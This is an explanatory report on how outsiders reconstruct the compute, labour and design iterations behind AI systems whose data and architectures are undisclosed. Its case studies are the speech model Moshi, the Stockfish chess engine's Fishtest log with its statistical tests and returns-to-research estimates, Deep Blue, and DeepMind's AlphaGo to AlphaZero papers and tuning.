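# Reconstructing the engineering effort behind AI systems when training data and architectures are undisclosed

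## What lies behind a published AI system and what an outsider can see

An AI system reaches the public as a finished product, such as a chess program or a chatbot with a version number. Its developers built it through trial and error, and they seldom publish much about the trials. Most leading companies also keep their models' training data and internal design secret. Academics, forecasters, regulators and rival companies therefore try to work out from public information how many people and how much computing the work took, and what material the developers used.

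Much of the work of reconstructing a published AI system's development is finding out how many versions the developer tried and dropped, and how good the second-best one was. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, a page of notes on the DeepMind program that beat a world-class Go professional in 2016, includes both questions. AlphaGo looked to outsiders like a leap in playing strength. If DeepMind discarded many designs along the way, though, strength probably rose in smaller steps inside the company, and only the public saw a leap. A second-best design that played far worse would suggest that progress was also abrupt inside the company.

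### What there is to reconstruct

Most current AI systems are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers called parameters. A model's size is the number of parameters it has. Training sets the parameters by repeatedly passing examples through the network, measuring the error in the output, and shifting every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

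A training run is a single training process under fixed settings. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in this sense in its study of the speech model Moshi. The settings, called hyperparameters, are choices that people or a search program make before or outside training, such as the learning rate (how far each step moves the parameters) or the number of layers in the network. The architecture specifies which operations the network performs and how they connect. The data are the examples the network trains on. Some game programs make their own data through self-play, which means playing against themselves and training on the games.

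The final training run produces the released model. For a language model, it includes a long pass over a very large body of text (pre-training), followed by shorter stages that shape how the model answers (post-training). Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating point operations (FLOP). Chips run below their peak speed in practice, and the share of peak speed that a training run achieves is its utilisation. An outsider who knows the hardware, running time and utilisation can calculate training compute by multiplication. For example, 1,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, running for 30 days at 40% utilisation, perform about 10^24 FLOP.

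Research compute, which companies report as R&D compute, is all the computing a developer uses to develop models, including final training runs. Exploratory compute is research compute minus the final training runs. It covers experiments, failed runs, models that are never released, and synthetic data (examples that a model generates for use in training).

A design iteration is one cycle of changing a system's data, architecture or settings, testing the result, and keeping or dropping the change. Runs differ so much in size that their number is a poor guide to the computing they used. In the Moshi logs, 13% of the runs used 89% of the compute. Another 42% took less than one GPU-day each (one graphics chip working for a day) and together used a negligible share of the total.

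Building an AI system also takes human labour. Researchers choose what to try, engineers keep the code and machines working, and data workers write, label or rank examples. A convenient unit for researchers' labour is the researcher-year, one researcher working full time for one year. Outsiders almost never know how many hours people worked, so they use an effort proxy, something observable that stands in for the work, such as the number of authors on a paper, the payroll or the lines of code. These proxies are rough. Counting authors, for example, gives the same weight to someone who spent two years on a project and someone who spent two weeks.

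### Finding a design and running it once

Anyone who has the data, code, settings and enough chips can repeat a final training run, but finding the design is separate work that can cost far more.

Moshi's development is unusually well documented because its developer, the Paris laboratory Kyutai, opened its training logs. Kyutai made 3,534 runs over nine months, excluding those for the text model on which Moshi builds. Of these, 1,472 failed because of bugs, bad settings or unsuitable design variants. Final training took less than 4% of the project's total compute. The proportion depended heavily on how new the component was. Total compute was about 6.5 times that of the final run for the text model, which has a fairly standard design, and about 40 times for the main speech model.

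The other 96% includes work that was not part of the search. About 11% of the total went on safety analyses and on ablation studies, which alter or remove one component at a time to see whether it mattered, and Kyutai did most of that work after the final model existed. Kyutai was also a new laboratory that started from nothing, so its logs include early exploration that an older laboratory would have done under a previous project. López-Rauhut and colleagues give this as one reason why other projects report a much larger share for final training.

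Two companies have broken down the cost of developing a model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), an annual scoring of what AI companies disclose, quotes IBM's estimate that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million. Data processing took $4 million, hyperparameter searches $2 million, the final pre-training run $2 million, and post-training and its experiments another $2 million. Because the last figure includes experiments, the final training run, including post-training, cost between $2 million and $4 million. The software company Writer reported spending $7–8 million on its model, with $6 million for compute and only about $1.5 million for R&D. The breakdowns may differ just because the two companies classify costs differently.

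In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) put the final run at under a quarter of R&D compute spending at each of three companies, OpenAI and two smaller Chinese developers. Most of the spending goes on the long process of exploration that comes before it. They argue that a rival who learns what works can therefore reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost. A rival can learn this from papers and rumours, or by training on the leader's outputs. Sometimes just knowing that something is possible narrows the search enough. How much this saves in practice is less clear. Epoch AI, the research group that published their analysis, points out elsewhere that the Chinese followers MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs.

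### The evidence open to outsiders

AI companies disclose little about their systems. Wan and colleagues scored 13 of them on disclosure in 2025 and found an average of about 41 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, although they had changed many of the criteria and made several stricter. Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much compute the final training run used, and only they gave a total that included experiments. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, scored zero in the category covering the model itself, which includes its size and architecture.

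Technical papers, where they exist, are the best source on architecture and hyperparameters, and some give the training compute and describe the data. They are a weak source on the number of attempts, because authors write up what worked. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) added up the compute behind the experiments in the papers that introduced 36 techniques, all of them later used in the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He treats the totals as a lower bound on what the researchers used, since failed and preliminary experiments are rarely published. Some author checklists are meant to fill this gap. The one reproduced in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) includes a guideline that a paper should disclose whether the whole project took more compute than the reported experiments. Even authors willing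 to disclose the total may no longer know it. That paper gives only an estimate for its original cloud runs, about 150 GPU-hours, because nobody kept the timings.

Test logs are direct evidence of design iterations and, if they include scores, of the second-best version. Few companies release them, but evidence of testing sometimes becomes public. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, companies could test unreleased models under false names. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, collected matches from the site and identified 27 private variants that Meta tested in the month before it released Llama 4. These variants may not have required 27 separate training runs from scratch, since late candidates often differ only in post-training or a few settings.

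Because the scores of Meta's variants stayed hidden, the researchers entered models from their own company, Cohere. Two final candidates for one model scored 1097 and 1059, and nine models, either older or from other companies, ranked between them on the leaderboard. But two identical copies of a smaller model scored 1069 and 1052, so a good part of the gap between best and second best can be noise. The margins of error for the two final candidates also overlap.

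An independent rebuild, in which another team tries to reproduce a system from its published description, measures the resources needed to run the design once, plus the labour of filling in whatever the description omitted. It is a poor measure of the work that went into finding the design, because the rebuilders know from the start that it works.

A model's outputs carry information about its data, size and architecture. Outsiders have only black-box access to a closed model, meaning they can send inputs and see outputs but cannot inspect its internals. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, which show its size and most of its architecture, though the data and code may remain secret. Outsiders cannot count the versions that developers discarded for either kind of model.

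Company accounts provide evidence about research compute and, through payroll, human labour. They cover a whole firm over a period, so attributing spending to one model requires further assumptions. The level of detail also varies between companies. Epoch AI could divide the expenses of MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) into R&D compute, other compute and staff, but could not separate out staff expenses for Anthropic.

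Regulatory filings mostly describe training data, and only in broad terms. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish the general sources of their training data and its approximate size, which they may give as a range. OpenAI and Anthropic have both complied, but the law firm Goodwin (2026) found that neither company's summary identifies specific datasets. The European Union has a standard template for such summaries. Kieran Maynard, who compiles the filings, counted eleven models from seven providers with summaries in this format, which also give data sizes only in broad ranges.

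The EU also requires developers to notify the European Commission when a model's training compute passes 10^25 FLOP and to supply their estimate and method, according to the trade site PPC Land. The figure needs careful interpretation because it includes compute used to generate synthetic data, which is exploratory compute in the sense used above. Copyright lawsuits can force documents about training data to be made public, but the risk of being sued also gives other developers a reason to disclose less.

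### Why the number of attempts matters

Forecasters disagree about whether AI will improve steadily or in jumps, and the answer depends partly on how many attempts each advance takes. If a large gain took only a few attempts, a small team could suddenly produce another. If it took thousands, progress should follow spending, so observers can track it through chip purchases and financial accounts. AlphaGo became an early test case when Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, cited a single laboratory's success with a simple architecture as evidence for sudden gains.

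The number of design trials can greatly change what a model costs to develop, even when the result is the same. Suppose two laboratories release the same model, identical down to the last parameter. Each spent $10 million on the final training run and $20,000 on each small-scale trial of a design. One, through luck or skill, found the design on its 5th trial, so it spent $100,000 on the search and $10.1 million in all. The other found it on its 5,000th trial, so it spent $100 million on the search and $110 million in all. A user could not tell from any test of the released model which laboratory had made it.

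A rival who obtains the complete design pays $10 million to reproduce the model, whether the original search for that design cost $100,000 or $100 million. A rival without the design must also pay for a search. If that search goes much as the original did, the total is $10.1 million in the first case and $110 million in the second. Knowing the design is therefore worth either $100,000 or $100 million to the rival, and an outsider cannot tell which from the model itself.

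The next advance would differ just as much between the two cases, assuming it is about as hard to find as the last one. A few people with rented chips could run five more trials, and nobody outside would have any warning. Another 5,000 trials would cost another $100 million, which would show up in hardware orders and financial statements. The longer search would probably also have turned up many near misses, so staff at that laboratory would have watched the model improve gradually. With only five trials, the second-best result could easily have been far behind the best.

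A low number of trials at one laboratory can still mislead an outsider. Suppose 1,000 laboratories make five trials each, and each trial has a 1 in 5,000 chance of success. Any given laboratory has about a 0.1% chance of finding the design, but the chance that at least one of them finds it is about 63%. If that laboratory publishes, an outsider who studies only its work will count five trials, although the field made 5,000.

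The evidence on which case is closer to the truth is mixed. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 language models on a broad multiple-choice test and attributed 80–90% of performance at the frontier to training compute, which supports the view that progress follows spending. They also found that models from the same company can differ more than 40-fold in how efficiently they turn compute into test scores, so design matters a good deal below the frontier. However, they calculated compute from each model's parameter count and amount of training data, which leaves out exploratory compute. Companies that can afford the largest final runs can probably afford the most experiments too, so this kind of comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

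Barnett's catalogue gives more support to those who expect surprises from small teams. About half of his 36 techniques took no more reported compute to develop than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, a small model by present standards. But his totals leave out failed attempts, and often the later, more compute-intensive tests of whether a technique still works in a large model. Among the techniques that needed more than negligible compute, the amount also grew about 2.5-fold a year, so past discoveries that took little compute are a doubtful guide to how much the next one will need.

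## Chess engines: a case where the attempts were recorded

IBM developed the chess program Deep Blue in private and described it afterwards. The volunteers who develop Stockfish, another chess program, have kept a public log of their trials since 2013. Comparing the two shows how much a log adds to a published account.

### Deep Blue

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997. Its designers, Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, published a detailed account of it in 2002. The machine searched possible sequences of moves and scored the positions they led to with an evaluation function, a formula that rates how good a position is for one side. A 30-node IBM supercomputer directed the search, and 480 custom chips, 16 per node, did most of the computation. Together they could examine up to about 200 million positions per second.

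The team built the evaluation function largely by hand. It weighted about 8,000 features of a position, such as the pawns sheltering a king. The designers wanted to include everything in chess books, plus terms to counter the known weaknesses of computers.

Their account describes some of the design iterations. An earlier Deep Blue, with 216 chips and about 6,400 features, lost to Kasparov in 1996. The team then redesigned the chip, more than doubled the number of chips, and added features to address problems they had seen in that match and in practice games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. An outsider can therefore compare two major versions. The account does not include a count of the features the team tried and dropped, so the number of smaller attempts between the versions remains unknown.

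Labour is easier to estimate. Hsu and Campbell moved from Carnegie Mellon University to IBM in 1989, and Hoane joined them soon afterwards. The three researchers' work until 1997 comes to about 24 researcher-years. The earlier machines at Carnegie Mellon, on which Deep Blue built, would add perhaps ten more. The total would be higher if it included the grandmasters who prepared the openings and the engineers who manufactured the chips. A reasonable guess is between 25 and 50 researcher-years.

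### How Fishtest works

Stockfish is a free chess engine that first appeared in 2008, and by November 2026 it was the strongest engine running on ordinary processors. Its developers test their changes on Fishtest, a system that spreads games across volunteers' computers. Soon after the system opened in 2013, Gary Linscott reported in *Beta for Stockfish distributed testing* that it had used up to six computers at a time and played over 400,000 games. By November 2026 the total had passed 10.3 billion games and 20,900 years of processor time.

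A developer starts by copying the source code, changing it, and submitting the change as a patch. Stockfish's *Creating my first test* asks for one idea per test and as little new code as possible. According to *Welcome to Fishtest*, a program on each volunteer's computer then downloads the current version and the patched one, compiles both, plays a batch of games between them, and uploads the results. The server updates the statistics as results arrive and stops the test once they are conclusive.

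The first games are fast, with 10 seconds per player plus a tenth of a second per move. If the patch passes, the developer starts another test with six times as much thinking time. The fast games screen out bad ideas using little computing time, and the slower games check that the patch still helps when the engine searches more deeply. A maintainer then reviews the patch and can still reject it, for example because it adds a lot of complexity for a small benefit.

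Chess programmers measure strength in Elo points. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64%, counting a draw as half a win. A successful patch to a mature engine is often worth only one or two points, which means an expected score of 50.1% to 50.3%. Detecting an advantage this small takes tens or hundreds of thousands of games.

To avoid playing more games than necessary, Fishtest uses a sequential probability ratio test. The test compares two hypotheses about a patch, for example that it adds 0 Elo and that it adds 2. The server works out how probable the results so far would be under each, and takes the logarithm of the ratio:

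LLR = ln [ P(results if the gain is 2) / P(results if the gain is 0) ]

The patch passes when this log-likelihood ratio reaches 2.94 and fails when it falls to −2.94. These limits, ±ln(0.95/0.05), give a patch that adds nothing about a 5% chance of passing and a patch worth 2 Elo about a 5% chance of failing.

A 2013 forum thread, *Stats and bench on Stockfish development site*, works through the test of one patch. The patched version won 8,174 games, lost 7,956 and drew 23,688. Under the fast test's hypotheses at the time, the wins contributed +224.74 to the ratio, the losses −219.52 and the draws −2.28. The sum was just over the 2.94 needed, so the patch passed after 39,818 games. The slower test used stricter hypotheses, under which the same results would have given −0.11 and the games would have continued. According to the thread, many patches passed the fast test and failed the slow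 one.

Under recent settings, a patch that adds nothing has less than a 1 in 400 chance of passing both tests. The fast test compares gains of 0 and 2 Elo, and such a patch has about a 5% chance of passing it. The slow test compares gains of 0.5 and 2.5 Elo, so the chance of passing it is below 5%.

### What the log adds up to

The results are public, so anyone can count the share of patches that pass by going through the individual test pages. According to Stockfish's own guides, a patch that makes the engine 0.25% faster has an even chance of passing the fast test, while the slow test requires a speedup of about 0.7% for the same chance. A 1% speedup passes with a probability of about 85%.

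If the average test took 50,000 to 200,000 games, 10.3 billion games would amount to about 50,000 to 200,000 tests. The range is wide because test lengths vary widely. A small search change in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251228-1355* (2025) passed after 141,120 fast games and 66,576 slow ones. Another, in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250426-1943* (2025), needed 62,496 fast games but 400,470 slow ones, because its advantage in the slow games was only about 0.9 Elo.

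The computing cost is easier to estimate. The 10.3 billion games took 20,900 years of processor time, or about 64 seconds per game. Repeating them all would cost about $3.7 million at an assumed price of 2 cents per processor core per hour. Nearly all of that is exploratory compute in the sense used for language models.

What counts as one test also varies. Some tests check that removing code does no harm, and these use more lenient limits. Tuning runs adjust many numerical settings at once, trying slightly different values every two games, so a single run can cover thousands of combinations. Developers may also combine two small patches that narrowly failed and test them together.

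Maintainers also sometimes depart from the usual sequence. Stockfish (2026) records a new neural network that failed its fast test after 189,184 games, but maintainers still added it to the engine after it passed the slow test in 37,902 games. The new design was larger, and the extra calculation probably weakened its play more in fast games than in slow ones.

### Estimating the returns to testing

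This record is long enough to study how much progress each additional trial brings. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) used the number of Fishtest tests completed per day as the research input and software efficiency as the output, meaning how much less computing the engine needs to play at a given strength.

They converted Elo to efficiency with a rule from the Stockfish project:

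efficiency gain = exp(ΔElo / 142.987)

For a gain of 100 Elo, this is exp(0.699), or 2.01. A version 100 Elo stronger than its predecessor should therefore match it with half the computing. Stockfish gained 120 Elo in the first 12 months of Fishtest, which converts to a factor of 2.3.

The constant comes from experiments on how much stronger an engine gets when it runs faster. Stockfish's *Useful data* gives a gain of 1.43 Elo for each 1% of extra speed in slow games, which matches the constant. In fast games the gain is 2.10 Elo, which would imply a constant of about 211, and 100 Elo would then correspond to only a 1.6-fold gain in speed.

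Erdil and colleagues fitted these data to a law that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for productivity growth:

(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

A is efficiency, I is research input, and the left-hand side is the proportional growth rate of efficiency. The constant θ sets the overall pace. A positive β means that progress becomes harder as the engine improves. The exponent λ measures how much running more tests at once speeds up progress. If λ is below 1, doubling the tests less than doubles the rate of progress, which can happen when people working in parallel duplicate each other's ideas.

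The ratio r = λ/β summarises the returns to research. Efficiency grows at a steady rate only if the fall in A^(−β) cancels the rise in I^λ, which happens when efficiency grows r times as fast as input.

For Stockfish, the best fit was β = 0.476, λ = 0.392 and r = 0.825. Suppose 100 tests a day for a year, or 36,500 tests, produce a gain of 100 Elo, which doubles efficiency. At the same pace, the next doubling would take 2^0.476, or 1.39, times as long and use about 50,800 tests. Because λ is below 1, finishing it within a year would take more tests, about 84,700 in all, or 232 a day.

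The standard error on r is 0.15, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 1.1. The true value could therefore be above or below 1, a threshold that matters in some models of AI systems doing research. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency (55% a year) by that of testing (23%) gives 2.4, almost three times the fitted value. This simpler method assumes that all progress comes from the growth in testing, whereas under the fitted law efficiency can rise even when the number of tests per day stays constant.

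The data also give some evidence that testing matters. A model in which the number of tests has no effect (λ = 0) fitted significantly worse (p ≈ 0.004). When the researchers fitted both models to the first 80% of the data and compared their predictions for the rest, the one that included testing did slightly better. Stockfish's notes for version 17.1 also describe a reliable supply of testing resources as key to the engine's progress. By contrast, Erdil and colleagues found no significant effect of researcher numbers on productivity in the United States economy. Researcher numbers and productivity had grown so closely together that 66 yearly observations carried about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent ones.

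In chess, however, the causation could partly run the other way, because developers may submit more patches and volunteers may lend more computers when the engine is already improving quickly. Erdil and colleagues could not find a suitable way to correct for this, and the bias could go in either direction.

Using tests per day as the input also ignores the length of each test. Fast tests in 2013 distinguished between gains 6 Elo points apart, on a slightly different scale, while recent ones distinguish between gains 2 points apart, which takes more games. If tests have become longer on average, computing has grown faster than the number of tests, and the return to computing is probably lower than 0.825.

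The conversion from Elo to efficiency may matter even more. In the Jones law, r is inversely proportional to the constant in that conversion, so using 211 instead of 143 would lower r from 0.825 to about 0.56. The standard error does not include this uncertainty.

Published ratings suggest that the conversion could also give factors that are too low. According to Stockfish's notes for version 17, it analyzes at least 6 times faster than version 14 at roughly the same quality, which would correspond to 256 Elo or more. But Computer Chess Index (2026), an independent rating list, rates version 17 only 61 to 113 points higher, depending on the thinking time. At the conversion rate of 143, those gains correspond to factors of only 1.5 to 2.2. Top engines draw many games, which probably compresses the differences on rating lists, and the speed comparison may come from a different kind of test.

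### The jump of 2020

Until 2020, Stockfish evaluated positions with a handwritten formula, as Deep Blue did. It then adopted NNUE, short for efficiently updatable neural network. A move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the engine can update part of the previous calculation instead of starting again. This makes the network fast enough to evaluate millions of positions on an ordinary processor. Programmers of engines for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, had developed the method.

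Version 12, released in September 2020, was the first with NNUE. The changes in the ratings from Computer Chess Index show how unusual it was:

| Versions | Newer version released | Short games | Long games | Very long games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 11 | January 2020 | +29 | +61 | +47 |
| 11 to 12 | September 2020 | +168 | +105 | +90 |
| 12 to 13 | February 2021 | +37 | +46 | +10 |

The 105-point gain in long games means that efficiency about doubled within eight months. Ordinary patches had also produced large gains over a longer period. According to its release notes, Stockfish 11 was 150 Elo stronger than the version that had lost to DeepMind's AlphaZero two years earlier. That is an efficiency gain of about 2.9-fold without NNUE.

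Erdil and colleagues allowed for sudden jumps in the random part of their model, but their simulations seldom produced one as large as the jump in 2020. That jump counts as chance in their model because the number of Fishtest tests doesn't explain when the idea behind it arrived. Shogi programmers had already done the work of finding the idea, and Fishtest recorded only the later work of adapting it to chess and improving it.

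Anyone estimating the effort behind version 12 therefore has to decide whose work to count. Erdil and colleagues see a case for counting either only the people who work on leading chess engines or all researchers on game-playing programs worldwide. In a new field, the narrow measure often grows much faster because it starts from a smaller base, and the choice can change the estimated returns considerably. The narrow measure is more useful for predicting how extra testing would affect Stockfish, and the broad one for estimating how much work an idea such as NNUE took.

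Stockfish kept importing ideas after NNUE. Version 18, released in January 2026, gave the network direct information about which pieces are under threat, and Stockfish's developers thank contributors in their notes for sharing research on the design. Coombs posted the release notes for a rival engine, PlentyChess, in *New engine releases & news H1 2026* (2026). They describe the threat inputs as a new design that Stockfish and other engines have since introduced. PlentyChess and Stockfish 19 also use information about pairs of pawns, but a log of Stockfish's tests cannot show which project had that idea first.

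Developers also train the networks outside Fishtest and upload the finished versions, so a network that followed dozens of failed training runs can appear in the log as a single test. Stockfish's notes for version 19 describe hundreds of billions of training positions, all scored by a network from Leela Chess Zero, a separate open-source engine. Fishtest's total of 20,900 years does not include the computing used to develop Leela.

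Fishtest does not record how many hours people work. The Chessprogramming wiki listed 162 developers on the system in June 2018 and 363 in July 2024, but some may have submitted one idea and others hundreds. Stockfish's log covers more than 10 billion games, but there is no estimate of the labor behind the engine, even one as rough as the 25 to 50 researcher-years estimated for Deep Blue.

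## AlphaGo to AlphaZero, 2016–2018: what the papers told and left out

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid. A typical position allows about 250 moves, compared with about 35 in chess. Until 2015, the best programs played like strong amateurs. DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google, built AlphaGo, which beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016. AlphaGo Zero followed in 2017. A few weeks later came AlphaZero, which also plays chess and shogi.

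DeepMind published a paper on each program that described the finished design in enough detail for other teams to build similar programs. The papers contain little about designs DeepMind tried and dropped, and the company has no public test log like Stockfish's.

### How self-play with tree search works

AlphaZero has the simplest design of the three. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and a value between −1 and 1 that predicts the game's result. The program improves on these quick guesses with Monte Carlo tree search, which selectively examines possible continuations.

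AlphaZero runs 800 simulations for each move in its training games. A simulation starts at the current position and follows moves that the search has already explored, at each step choosing the move with the highest score:

score = Q + c · P · √T / (1 + N)

Q is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through this move, and P is the probability the network assigns to the move. N is the number of simulations that have chosen the move, and T is the sum of N over all moves from that position. The second term shrinks as N grows, so the search gradually shifts to moves it has tried less often. The constant c controls the strength of this effect.

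Suppose 100 simulations have passed through a position. Move A has a probability of 0.5, an average value of 0.10 and 60 visits, while move B has a probability of 0.1, an average value of 0.05 and 5 visits. With c = 1, the scores are 0.18 for A and 0.22 for B, so the next simulation tries B. With c = 0.25, they are 0.12 and 0.09, so it tries A instead.

When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the program updates the averages along the path. After the last simulation, the program picks a move at random, favouring those with the most visits. It plays both sides until the game ends, and training then adjusts the network to reduce this error:

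(z − v)² − Σ π · log p + a small penalty on large parameters

Here z is the result of the game, v the predicted value, π the share of simulations that chose each move, and p the network's probability for that move. The first term pulls the predicted value towards the real result, and the second pulls the probabilities towards the search's move shares. A better network makes the search stronger, and the stronger search produces better games to train on.

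The developers have to choose the size of the network, the number of simulations, the constant c, the learning rate and the weight of each term in the error. They also decide how much random noise to add so that the program tries unusual moves. Testing another value for a training setting can require a new training run.

The 2016 AlphaGo had more parts than AlphaZero. According to the outline in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), DeepMind first trained a policy network to predict experts' moves, then improved it in games against earlier versions of itself. DeepMind also trained a separate value network on self-play games to predict the result. During play, the search combined the value network's estimate with the results of rollouts, fast simulated games played to the end.

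### What DeepMind disclosed

Descriptions of the 2016 paper give exact figures for the policy network. *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* (2017) reports that it had 13 layers, mostly with 192 filters each, and learned from 28.4 million positions to predict 57% of expert moves. *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (2017) calculates from the layer sizes that the network had about 4.6 million parameters, and puts the number of human games in the training data at 160,000.

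*AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) summarises the changes made for that program, which used no human games, rollouts or hand-designed inputs and had one network instead of the earlier two. The AlphaZero preprint, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), gives the fullest account of the computing used. In the table, a plane is a grid of numbers that describes one aspect of the board, such as where the black stones are, and a TPU is a Google chip designed for neural networks.

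| | AlphaGo (2016) | AlphaGo Zero (2017) | AlphaZero (2017 preprint) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 20 | 17 | 13 |
| Networks | separate policy and value networks | one | one for each game |
| Inputs for Go | 48 planes | 17 planes | 17 planes |
| Human games | 160,000 | none | none |
| Self-play games | 30 million for the value network | 25,000 per iteration | 44 million in chess, 24 million in shogi, 21 million in Go |
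| Training time | several months for the version that beat Lee | 3 days, and 40 days for the strongest version | 9 hours in chess, 12 in shogi, 34 in Go |
| Hardware for playing | up to 280 GPUs and 1,920 CPUs | 4 TPUs | 4 TPUs |

The last row shows the hardware used for play, not training. AlphaZero plays on 4 TPUs, but DeepMind used 5,000 to generate its self-play games and 64 newer ones to train the network. The three final training runs took a total of 55 hours, or about 275,000 TPU-hours of self-play. University of Alberta course notes list the number and type of machines used to train AlphaGo Zero as unknown to outsiders.

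Silver and Hassabis rule out the possibility, also raised in the notes, that AlphaGo Zero started from AlphaGo's parameters. They describe a network that began by playing at random, with no knowledge of Go. Its designers could still have reused settings from AlphaGo, since they had already built several versions of it and knew which settings had worked.

A few rejected designs are known. According to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), DeepMind tried several filter counts for AlphaGo and found that 192 gave the best balance between strength and speed. For AlphaZero, the team tried a simpler encoding of chess and shogi moves, which gave almost the same final result but trained slightly more slowly. Silver and colleagues add that training worked well with many reasonable board representations, but they do not say how many alternatives they tried or how much computing these took.

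DeepMind also withheld its source code and trained parameters, although *AlphaDDA* (2021) cites pseudocode, an outline of the program's steps, from the 2018 journal paper on AlphaZero. *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020) reports that a team trying to rebuild the programs found that missing details in the first AlphaGo paper hindered its work. Tanksley and Wunsch (2019), in *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering*, estimate that releasing the code and parameters would have cut the cost of replication by several orders of magnitude. They also think DeepMind spent many millions of dollars on computing, and more on labour and failed models. This is plausible, but they offer no accounts or logs to support it.

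DeepMind's three papers have 28 different authors, and 10 of the 17 on the AlphaGo Zero paper also co-wrote the first paper. The author lists leave out some people who contributed. Ziyu Wang and Nando de Freitas are among the seven people who wrote DeepMind's later paper on tuning AlphaGo, but neither is listed on any of the three.

### The later paper on tuning

*Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2018) appeared almost three years after the first AlphaGo paper. It is short, but it reports measured gains from previously undisclosed design iterations. The team tuned the settings that govern play, such as c in the search formula, because it already had fairly reliable ways to choose the training settings.

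At first the team varied one setting at a time. For each value, AlphaGo played 1,000 games against a fixed version of itself, with five seconds per move. A game lasted about 20 minutes, and 400 GPUs took 6.7 hours to play all 1,000. Testing five values for each of six settings would have taken 8.3 days, or about 80,000 GPU-hours.

The team therefore switched to Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to predict the win rate of untested settings and the uncertainty of each prediction. The next candidate is the one with the largest expected improvement:

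EI(θ) = E[ max( f(θ) − f*, 0 ) ]

Here θ is a set of values for the settings, f(θ) is the uncertain win rate with those values, and f* is a target, usually the best result so far. A candidate can rank first because its predicted win rate is high, or because the prediction is so uncertain that the true rate might be high. This let the team tune 3 to 10 settings at once with only 50 games per candidate.

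A win rate from 50 games has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The statistical model reduces this error by combining results from similar settings, but the method is still better suited to finding large gains and would almost certainly miss the one or two Elo points gained from a typical Stockfish patch. The AlphaGo team expected to find good values after testing a few hundred candidates. At 50 games each, 200 candidates would take 10,000 games, or about 27,000 GPU-hours if each game used as much computing as in the earlier tests.

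Before the match with Lee Sedol, tuning the search raised AlphaGo's win rate against its untuned self from 50% to 63.2% in one design iteration and to 64.4% in another, gains of 94 and 103 Elo. The team also tuned very fast versions of AlphaGo that generated training games, and four of these gained 300, 285, 145 and 129 Elo. With a new formula for dividing up thinking time, AlphaGo won 66.5% of games against a version that spent 30 seconds on every move. All these results come from self-play, so they may overstate the improvement against other opponents.

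Some of the tuning took human insight as well as computing. The team wanted the balance between the value network and rollouts to change during a game, so they wrote a formula with one setting for the starting balance and another for how fast it changed. Tuning these by hand failed because the best value of one depended on the other. A plot then showed that the good combinations all gave about the same balance near move 150, and AlphaGo's games against itself were usually decided between moves 150 and 200. The team rewrote the formula with move 150 as its reference point, so that the two settings could be tuned separately. The final formula alone doesn't reveal these failed attempts.

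Over successive versions of AlphaGo, tuning put more and more weight on the value network, which eventually led DeepMind to abandon rollouts. At least part of AlphaGo Zero's simplicity therefore came from work on its more complicated predecessors. DeepMind also tuned AlphaGo Zero's search with Bayesian optimisation and reused the settings in AlphaZero. AlphaZero needed little tuning for chess and shogi, but its settings came from a long period of tuning for Go.

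Chen and colleagues mention "many design iterations" but do not report the number of iterations, the total computing used, or the results of rejected versions.

### How much the settings matter

The missing tuning records would matter less if almost any reasonable settings worked. In *Hyper-Parameter Sweep on AlphaZero General*, Wang, Emmerich and colleagues (2019) complain that none of the three system papers sufficiently discusses how to choose settings. They trained an open AlphaZero-like program on a small version of the board game Othello, testing a low, a default and a high value for each of 12 settings.

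*Analysis of Hyper-Parameters for AlphaZero-Like Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) covers the same 12 settings and concludes that training is highly sensitive to them. For example, extra training sometimes made the program weaker. But a few settings made no clear difference, and because the sweep ran each value only once, some of the differences could be chance. Trying every combination of three values per setting would take 3^12, or 531,441, runs, which is about 2,700 years on one graphics chip at the default running time of 44 hours.

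Settings also matter in Go. Wu, Wei and Wu (2020), in *Accelerating and Improving AlphaZero Using Population Based Training*, trained eight programs on a 9×9 board, each for a million games. The programs differed only in learning rate and in the weight of the value term in the training error. The best program was trained with double weight on that term and, at its peak, won about 80% of its games against the other seven. Programs trained with half the weight did worst. According to Wu and colleagues, DeepMind had weighted the value and policy terms equally without investigating further.

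On the full-size board, their program stopped improving at a win rate of about 47% against ELF OpenGo, Facebook's open version of AlphaZero. Adjusting the same two settings automatically during training raised the win rate to as much as 74%, a gain of about 200 Elo. The method trains 16 networks that play one another, so some of the gain may have come from more varied opponents.

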